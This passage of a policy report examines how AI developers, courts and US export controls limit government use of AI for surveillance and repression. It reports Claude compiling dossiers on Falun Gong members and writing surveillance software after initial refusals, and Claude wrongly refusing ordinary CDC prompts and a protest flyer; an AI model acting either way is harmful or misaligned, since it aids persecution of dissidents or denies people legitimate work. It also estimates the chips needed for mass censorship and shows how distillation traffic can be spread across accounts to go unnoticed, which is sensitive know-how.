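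The word "lawful" weakens that last promise in an autocracy. In Thailand and Saudi Arabia, which enforce laws against criticizing the authorities, a government could argue that a jailed critic had no lawful right to exercise. OpenAI separately refuses to support gross violations of human rights, which should cover the worst cases.

OpenAI's definition of "domestic" surveillance leaves a larger gap. It covers a government's surveillance of its own population or of other people within its jurisdiction. A Uyghur activist who has settled in Germany may fall outside both groups, so the ban doesn't clearly cover transnational repression.

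OpenAI says it gives priority to partners that share its values, but concedes that some important US allies may not fit a framework based on democracy. In those cases it will weigh strategic alignment alongside human rights, oversight and the risks of the particular project. A request for OpenAI's models from the UAE's security agencies would test this approach.

### Values trained into the models

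Developers also try to train limits into the models themselves. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document that the company uses in training, addresses illegitimate power. Anthropic reasons that people who seized power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers and officials, and that AI could make that cooperation unnecessary. It therefore wants Claude to refuse to help, as some soldiers and officials would have, even if Anthropic asks. Forethought raises the same worry about obedient machines in its report on coups. The constitution covers the models Anthropic offers to the general public, but not necessarily the special versions it makes for security agencies.

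OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. In a reply that Amnesty International published, OpenAI (2026) said it designs its standards for commercial models to keep the models from facilitating abuses such as persecution and mass domestic surveillance.

A model has trouble applying such values because a single request rarely shows whether the power behind it is legitimate. A programmer who wants to match phone numbers with subscribers' names may work for a phone company's billing department or for an intelligence service. Making the model more suspicious would also inconvenience innocent people. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A worse side effect appeared in the Oversight Board's test, where several models were more reluctant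 to write a protest flyer against Xi Jinping than one against an elected leader.

### Refusals and detection

Most of the evidence on enforcement comes from Anthropic's September report. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026) reviews the report's surveillance cases. One operation planned to flood journalists at an exile news outlet with mass complaints and bots. Claude refused several of the operation's requests, including help with covert interrogation and creating fake personas in bulk. Claude also refused the Chinese police academy student at first, but later complied.

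Requests for software met less resistance. Mali's platform is the largest example, and Axios describes Iranian operators who used Claude to build a Firefox extension that collected people's identities from social networks. This is probably because surveillance code looks much like other code, while a request for an interrogation plan is obviously alarming. But Claude also compiled files on Catholic cardinals and members of Falun Gong, which doesn't look like ordinary software work.

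We can't tell from these cases how often refusals succeed. An operator who gives up after the first refusal leaves little to investigate, and Anthropic describes the cases it chose as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse.

When a model doesn't refuse, the developer has to notice the misuse. Anthropic caught some operations early. One, still in a trial stage, had more than 255 artificial social media accounts ready, but Anthropic found no evidence that it had used them against real targets.

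In an October 2026 commentary for Just Security, a law and policy journal, three researchers at the Citizen Lab, which investigates digital attacks on civil society, proposed a better way to find such operations. They advise developers to look for accounts that combine monitoring social media, locating people, profiling their vulnerabilities and inferring their politics, rather than rely on words associated with repression.

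An example with invented numbers shows why a combination helps. Suppose a developer has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to surveillance units, and 2% of the others do some social media monitoring. Flagging everyone who monitors social media would produce about 200,000 false alarms. If one in ten of those accounts also had the second trait, one in ten of that group had the third, and one in ten of that smaller group had the fourth, then requiring all four would cut the false alarms to about 200. A few people could read those cases along with the 1,000 surveillance accounts. Somebody would still have to read each case before closing an account, because the 200 would include some of the people the rule is meant to protect, such as human rights investigators who identify abusive police officers from photographs.

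### Closing accounts and warning others

Anthropic banned the accounts in every surveillance case it reported. The effect of a ban depends on what the customer was getting from the model. After a ban, the Chinese religious-affairs office has to find another model that does the work equally well or go back to hiring analysts. In Mali, Claude had already written the software, so the ban came too late to stop the platform.

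So developers most need to stop surveillance software before the model writes it, which is where the refusals seem to be weakest.

Bans and safeguards also push some operators to open-weight models, which hinders them if those models are worse or if they have to buy computers to run them.

If an operation reached beyond Claude, Anthropic passed identifying details to other companies and to authorities "as appropriate". Another developer can use these details to find the same operator on its own service, as happened when OpenAI tipped off Anthropic about the Kenyan campaign. Telling the authorities is less straightforward when the offender is a government. Warning the police in Bamako about the platform would have meant reporting it to the state that had ordered it. But police in a country where exiles live might be able to protect them.

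Companies disclose voluntarily, and each decides what to include. Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (October 2025) describes how the company banned accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, that had used ChatGPT to plan surveillance and profile critics. Because the companies don't report in a common format, outsiders can't tell whether a developer that discloses little has few such customers or hasn't looked for them.

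### What Citizen Lab asked for

The Citizen Lab researchers base their recommendations on the United Nations principles on business and human rights. They want AI companies to treat transnational repression as its own category, separate from domestic surveillance and influence operations, and to act in three areas.

The first is disclosure and notification. The researchers praise the detail in Anthropic's report, but point out that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI may be seeing similar operations, which outsiders can't assess without standardized reports. They also want companies to warn the people targeted, as Google and Apple already do for users they believe state-backed hackers have attacked. This is harder for an AI developer, because an activist in a police file probably doesn't have an account with the company whose model compiled it. The researchers therefore suggest warning whole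 communities, in languages and formats their members can understand. A general warning that someone is compiling files on Tibetan Buddhists abroad would reach people the developer can't identify, without revealing to the police which individuals it knows about. It would be less useful to someone who needs to know whether they are on a list.

The researchers credit Anthropic with repeatedly stopping operations before they reached a large scale, but note that some refusals did not last.

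Third, they demand that companies preserve evidence. A closed account may hold the best record of who asked for a dossier and when, and a victim could need that record years later to bring a case. But deleting users' data promptly protects everyone else, so a company would have to keep records only from accounts it has investigated.

As of November 8, the website that summarized the commentary had found no public reply from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI. Anthropic's September report came out a month before the commentary, so it wasn't a reply. The researchers caution that the report covers only what one company could see over a short period and doesn't show that the surveillance led to physical attacks.

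### The Pentagon asks for "all lawful uses"

In all these cases the developer could close the account and the customer could do little about it. The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested whether a developer can enforce its rules against a powerful elected government.

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic signed an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon permitted much that its public policy forbids, including some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but kept two bans, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

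Both bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't directly see how the department used Claude and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use. The version of Claude built for national security customers included software that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores.

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Dario Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from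 doing any business with the company.

Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to be safe for either use. It added that existing law was never written to address the surveillance AI makes possible, so the word "lawful" protects Americans less than it appears to. For instance, the law may let an agency look at a person's public posts because an agent could only ever read a few people's, but a model can read everyone's. Anthropic also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

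The government argued that elected officials, not a company, decide how the military fights. Hegseth said other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. According to Lawfare, the government said in court that it distrusted Anthropic and feared that undisclosed guardrails reflecting the company's private morality could endanger soldiers and civilians.

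Congress and the courts should set limits on surveillance, and a company that set them for the whole government would be overstepping. But Anthropic was refusing to sell a particular use, and the Pentagon could still buy it elsewhere. The fear that a model might refuse an order in the middle of an operation is more serious, since the Centers for Disease Control had run into unwanted refusals. That is a reason to choose a different model, but it doesn't explain why a contractor should have to stop using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

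### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had labeled Anthropic a risk under two different laws, and the company challenged them in two courts.

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. The government had dropped its claim that the company had backdoor access to its models inside military systems, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining objection was a lack of trust, which officials linked to Anthropic's criticism in the press. Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its views. She noted that after calling Anthropic a danger, the Pentagon had kept negotiating with it and had written that the two sides were "very close". She blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but accepted that the Pentagon can choose its own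 suppliers.

On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on the second law, two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found it reasonable to exclude the company after it refused to allow the two uses, and rejected the claim of retaliation. The judges took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

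Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. The company argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

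For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its supply chain, and a developer that keeps its rules against a government's wishes can lose far more than the contract. The penalty might have been greater without a court willing to rule against the president, which a developer in an autocracy could not count on.

### OpenAI's contract

Hours after Anthropic's deadline, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a Pentagon contract. OpenAI said the contract had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified use of AI, including Anthropic's, and that it had asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company. OpenAI named three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions.

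Critics asked what would happen when the law allowed something that the red lines forbade. Tech Policy Press points out that the Pentagon's insistence on being able to use AI for any lawful purpose implies that it considers some domestic mass surveillance legal, and that OpenAI had defended the contract by listing the laws the department would obey. OpenAI amended the contract within days. Under the new clause, which Townhall reproduces from Altman's post, the department would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, consistent with applicable laws. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services unless the two sides changed the contract.

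EFF objects that the government has long read "applicable laws" loosely enough to permit mass surveillance, and has fought to keep courts from reviewing it. The word "intentionally" is also ambiguous. An agency that lawfully intercepts foreigners' messages also collects messages from the Americans who write to them, and the two sides could disagree about whether searching those counts as intentional surveillance of Americans. Excluding the intelligence agencies removes the most obvious cases. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's head of national security partnerships gave a similar assurance, relayed by a colleague, that the contract doesn't cover work under Title 50, the part of US law that governs most covert intelligence gathering.

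Anthropic's ban would have applied to mass surveillance whether or not it was legal, so its wording was stricter than the amended clause, but Anthropic couldn't have detected a violation. OpenAI says its July principles apply to this contract. They call for audit logs and other technical checks where the risk warrants them, but OpenAI acknowledges in them that it may have limited visibility into sensitive work. The Intercept (2026) complains that OpenAI has given the public no proof that the contract keeps to the company's red lines.

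The dispute also did little to protect people outside the United States. Irion (2026), in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?*, observes that even Anthropic objected only to surveillance of Americans, while US law explicitly permits intercepting the communications of foreigners abroad. Irion also doubts that contract terms can restrain an army, and wants binding international rules. OpenAI's July definition of domestic surveillance is broader than the March clause because it covers any government's surveillance of its own people, but it still doesn't protect a Kenyan or a Brazilian from surveillance by the Pentagon.

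## Controls on chips, computing power and model access

A developer cannot cut off a ministry that runs an open-weight model on its own computers. The ministry still needs chips, and the US government can influence who gets the best ones because they depend on American technology. US controls can make it harder for an autocracy to train a model that rivals the best American ones. But they barely affect propaganda, censorship or the monitoring of what people write, because about three dozen chips of a 2022 design could score 100 million posts a day.

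### Who controls what

Governments control the sale of chips. A chipmaker such as Nvidia needs a license from the US Commerce Department to sell its best chips to certain countries. Customers can also rent chips over the internet from a cloud company or data center, which decides whom to serve. Until November 2026, US export rules left that decision almost entirely to the company. The developer of a hosted model decides who can use it, although in June 2026 the US government overrode Anthropic.

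Chip exporters, cloud companies and model developers know different things about their customers. An exporter knows who bought the chips but not who will be using them in two years. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but it has usually promised not to look at what the customer does with them, as Microsoft had with Unit 8200. Only the developer of a hosted model can read the requests and see, for example, that somebody is compiling files on Falun Gong.

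### How much computing power an autocrat needs

Suppose a censorship agency wants a model to judge every post on a large social network. At 100 million posts a day and 200 tokens per post, the model has to process 20 billion tokens a day, or about 231,000 a second.

Published speed tests of open-weight models show how many chips that takes. In 2026, Lambda, an American cloud company, tested a small model from Meta and a larger one from OpenAI on the industry's standard benchmark. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) gives the speed of a much larger Chinese model on older chips.

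| Model | Chips in the test | Tokens per second | Chips needed for 20 billion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 8 Nvidia B200 | 160,403 | 12 |
| GPT-OSS 120B (OpenAI) | 4 Nvidia GB300 | 60,220 | 16 |
| DeepSeek | 8 Nvidia H100 | 52,300 | 36 |

The benchmark counts the tokens a model writes, whereas the DeepSeek figure is for reading. LMSYS found that reading was more than twice as fast as writing, so the two American models could probably run on fewer chips than the table shows. But posts arrive in bursts, and the model also has to read instructions about what to look for. If this multiplied the work by ten, the agency would need 360 H100s. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the basic 36 would cost about $630,000 a year.

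Propaganda needs even less computing power. At 200 tokens each, writing the 448 million posts that the Chinese state was estimated to fabricate each year would take about one H100 running continuously. Compiling files on individuals also takes little computing power. If each of the Chinese religious-affairs office's investigations used a million tokens, 2,000 investigations a month would use 2 billion tokens, a tenth of what the censor's model processes in a day.

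Training a leading model takes far more computing power than scoring posts. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took about 5×10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Newer models have probably taken more. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, an H100 can do at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. At that speed, training Grok 4 would take a single H100 about 8,000 years, and the 36 chips scoring posts more than 200 years. The actual times would be longer, since chips in a training run never reach their maximum speed.

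Two uses that the estimate leaves out need far more computing power. One is using a model to interpret live video from a national network of cameras, although ordinary face recognition ran on older hardware years ago. The other is replacing officials with AI agents, as the UAE says it will do. If 100,000 agents each wrote 50 tokens a second continuously, they would need about 1,800 H100s at the speed LMSYS measured for writing, plus more to reread their files. Chip controls are therefore more likely to slow an autocrat who wants to replace officials with AI agents than one who wants to read their mail.

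### Selling chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, first restricted China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened the limits a year later. The bureau said it aimed to stop China from buying or making chips "critical for military advantage".

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended export licensing to the whole world. It put close allies in the top group, countries such as Saudi Arabia and the UAE in the middle, and China among those at the bottom. An organization in a middle-group country could have imported up to 1,700 H100s without a license, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. That is about 47 times what the imagined censor needs, so even the broadest chip rule the US has written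 would not have stopped a Gulf interior ministry from reading everybody's posts.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it in November 2026. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, had warned that the limits could drive countries such as Saudi Arabia and the UAE toward Chinese technology and open-source models, which the limits were meant to prevent. The rule never took effect, so nobody can check that prediction.

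Policy on sales to China also changed several times. In April 2025 the administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to meet US limits, and three months later it allowed them again, as Becher (2025) describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. It then approved sales of the much more powerful H200. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the usual presumption of refusal with case-by-case review.

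Under the licenses, shipments to China may not exceed half of what Nvidia ships to American users. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the Chinese importer must also vet its own customers and keep blacklisted organizations from using the chips, even remotely. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) doubts that anyone can verify this inside China, where owners can move chips after import and shell companies can hide the real user. Even perfect checks would do little for Chinese citizens, because the license conditions mainly concern foreign militaries and blacklisted buyers. A social media company that used H200s to censor its own users would probably meet these conditions.

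The US can blacklist companies for their part in repression, as it did in 2019 with several Chinese surveillance companies, including Hikvision and SenseTime, over abuses in Xinjiang. A blacklist applies to purchases of any size. But the 36 chips in the example would fit into five servers, which a blacklisted company can get someone else to order.

In July 2026 a US Commerce Department official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had arrived in China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). China's own government was holding them back. By August it had let ByteDance and Tencent import some under its own licenses, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland and that Chinese chips were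 already taking over the market.

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the third quarter, then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If each chip cost $30,000, that would be 80,000 chips, enough to run more than 2,000 copies of the imagined censorship system.

### Renting chips

For years, Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced chips could rent them abroad. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes how Megaspeed International put billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips into data centers in Southeast Asia and sold the capacity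 to Chinese technology companies. Another Chinese company, INF Tech, rented 2,300 advanced Nvidia chips through a data center in Indonesia, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to bring such rentals under export controls. On May 31, BIS confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need a license to obtain advanced chips wherever they operate (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). The guidance did not affect chips the subsidiaries were already running.

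The main change is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19. Exporters now need a license to supply chips to any data center, anywhere, that they know will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centers have to check who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. Those that were already selling that much power to such companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a license. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need licenses, with an exception for American companies.

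"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the limit applies to a data center's combined supply to these companies and that linked data centers count as one.

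A limit at that level can cover the training of a strong model but not its everyday use. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made for China. Renting that many would be almost three times the limit. The 36 chips that could score 100 million posts with a DeepSeek model are less than a twentieth of it.

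The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that social media companies use, because they "do not pose the same national security threat". That may be true of American security, but these systems determine which posts people see, and a platform can censor a complaint without deleting it by showing it to nobody. China's government considers such systems important enough to make large platforms register them. The threats BIS lists include new weapons, cyber-espionage and "weaponized disinformation", but none concerns how a government treats its own citizens.

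The rental limit doesn't cover most autocracies. Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Egypt need licenses to buy advanced chips, but they aren't under a US arms embargo, so an Egyptian ministry can rent 36 chips from any cloud company that accepts it as a customer. These rules don't require the company to ask what the ministry wants the chips for.

How strictly the government will enforce the rule is also uncertain. Commerce normally writes such rules and has to run this one, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. Chris McGuire, who used to work on technology at the State Department, told The Wall Street Journal that Commerce had resisted it "to the bitter end".

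### The June 2026 order

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic announced that a US export-control directive required it to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It switched both off for every customer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls to restrict access to frontier models. Anthropic called the order disproportionate, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*.

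The US government restricted exports of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 over cybersecurity concerns. The Commerce Department reviewed the models and lifted the restrictions on June 30 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

An order based on nationality is very hard to apply to a chatbot. Anthropic can't tell from a Boston billing address whether a customer is American, and it asks for identity documents only in some cases. As a result, an order aimed at foreigners also cut off Americans.

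The episode shows that a government can withdraw a hosted model from the whole world almost at once, which it cannot do with chips it has already let a country buy. But the order applied equally to a hospital in Denmark and a secret police force. Neither the order nor identity checks on the top models would have caught the state-aligned operators on Claude, who used less capable models.

Withdrawing a model also discourages foreign customers from depending on it. Governments that saw Fable 5 withdrawn for 18 days have a new reason to want a "sovereign" system like the one Mistral is helping to build in Saudi Arabia.

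### Copies that nobody can recall

The models in the speed tests are all open-weight, and American companies made two of them. Compressed to four bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 8B takes up about 4 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Export rules cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. The diffusion rule would have controlled the parameters only of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The November rule removed that control.

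Chip limits can still affect which models autocrats can download. If Chinese developers have less computing power, their next open-weight model may be weaker than it would have been, and so may the tools of every police force that relies on it. But this would only delay better tools, and existing models already handle a censor's routine work.

Distillation shortens the delay. A developer trains a weaker model to imitate a stronger model's answers, which takes far less computing power than learning the same skills from scratch. In 2025, DeepSeek used this method to improve smaller open-weight models from Meta and Alibaba, with about 800,000 examples from its own R1 model. If each example were 5,000 tokens long, buying that many examples from a hosted model at $10 per million tokens would cost about $40,000.

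Developers can ban distillation in their terms and look for customers who seem to be doing it, but the traffic is easy to disguise. For example, 800,000 requests spread over 100 accounts and a month come to about 270 per account per day, which looks like ordinary business use. Keeping a model's parameters secret protects it only partly, because anyone who can buy enough of its answers can copy some of its abilities.

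### Data centers in the Gulf

Some people argue that autocracies should rent AI from American companies rather than own it, because the companies can stop the service. Gunitsky points out that a Gulf monarchy whose systems run in a data center operated by OpenAI and Oracle depends partly on Washington, and that the June order showed that Washington is willing to withdraw access. The UAE could easily replace 36 chips, but it would have much more trouble replacing the thousands that a government run by AI agents would need, so it has more to lose as it automates more of the state.

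The counterargument is that the ruler can use the service until somebody stops it. He can keep some of what he gains, such as finished software and files on his opponents. He may even be safer because the operators are foreign. Gunitsky calls foreign guards rulers' oldest device for preventing coups, from the Varangian Guard of the Byzantine emperors to the foreign battalion that Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid Erik Prince's company half a billion dollars to build in 2011. Foreign engineers, like foreign soldiers, have no faction at court to support. Gunitsky and Schneier's warning about engineers who betray the ruler therefore applies less to American engineers than to local ones, unless Washington turns against him.

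Both arguments are weak for scoring posts, because a ministry could do nearly as much with its own servers and would lose little if an American data center cut it off. They are strongest for running much of a government, which takes so much computing power and such capable models that the regime could not easily replace what the host provides. The host could therefore hurt the regime by cutting off access. The question is then whether the host would do so for the sake of the country's citizens.

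There is little reason to expect an American company or the US government to cut off a Gulf state's AI because of how that state treats its critics, and none appears to have done so. Washington ordered the June shutdown over cybersecurity, and it treats the Gulf monarchies as partners. The companies have money at stake there. Shutting down a system that also issues permits and runs clinics would hurt the public, which makes the threat less believable. Microsoft withdrew services from Unit 8200 only after journalists exposed what the unit was doing.

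Small surveillance systems would also be hard to detect. OpenAI's planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi could run about 500,000 chips, if each takes 2 kilowatts including its share of the cooling. Nobody would find a 36-chip surveillance system there from electricity use or the size of a bill. The operators would have to know which agency was renting the chips and be able to look at what it was doing with them.

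### What a developer can decide for itself

A developer can't decide who buys chips or what people run on rented ones. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and the top five developers together probably used less than half.

A developer can decide whether to publish a model's parameters. One more open-weight model makes little difference for sorting posts, but it matters more for the engineering that Claude did in Mali for a consultant. That work needed a capable model but only one customer's worth of computing power, so no limit on chips would have stopped the consultant. A developer could test whether a model can do this kind of engineering before releasing it.

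A company can also keep its model on computers it controls instead of giving a government customer a copy, as the Saudi case showed. Withdrawing the service is easier if each agency has a separate account, because the company can then cut off the interior ministry without affecting the health ministry's clinics.

Finally, it can decide how much to learn about its users in case it receives another order like June's. A company that knew its users' nationalities could have kept serving Americans, and Greenberg Traurig advises developers to consider whether they need such controls. But these records would add to the danger that identity checks already pose to dissidents.
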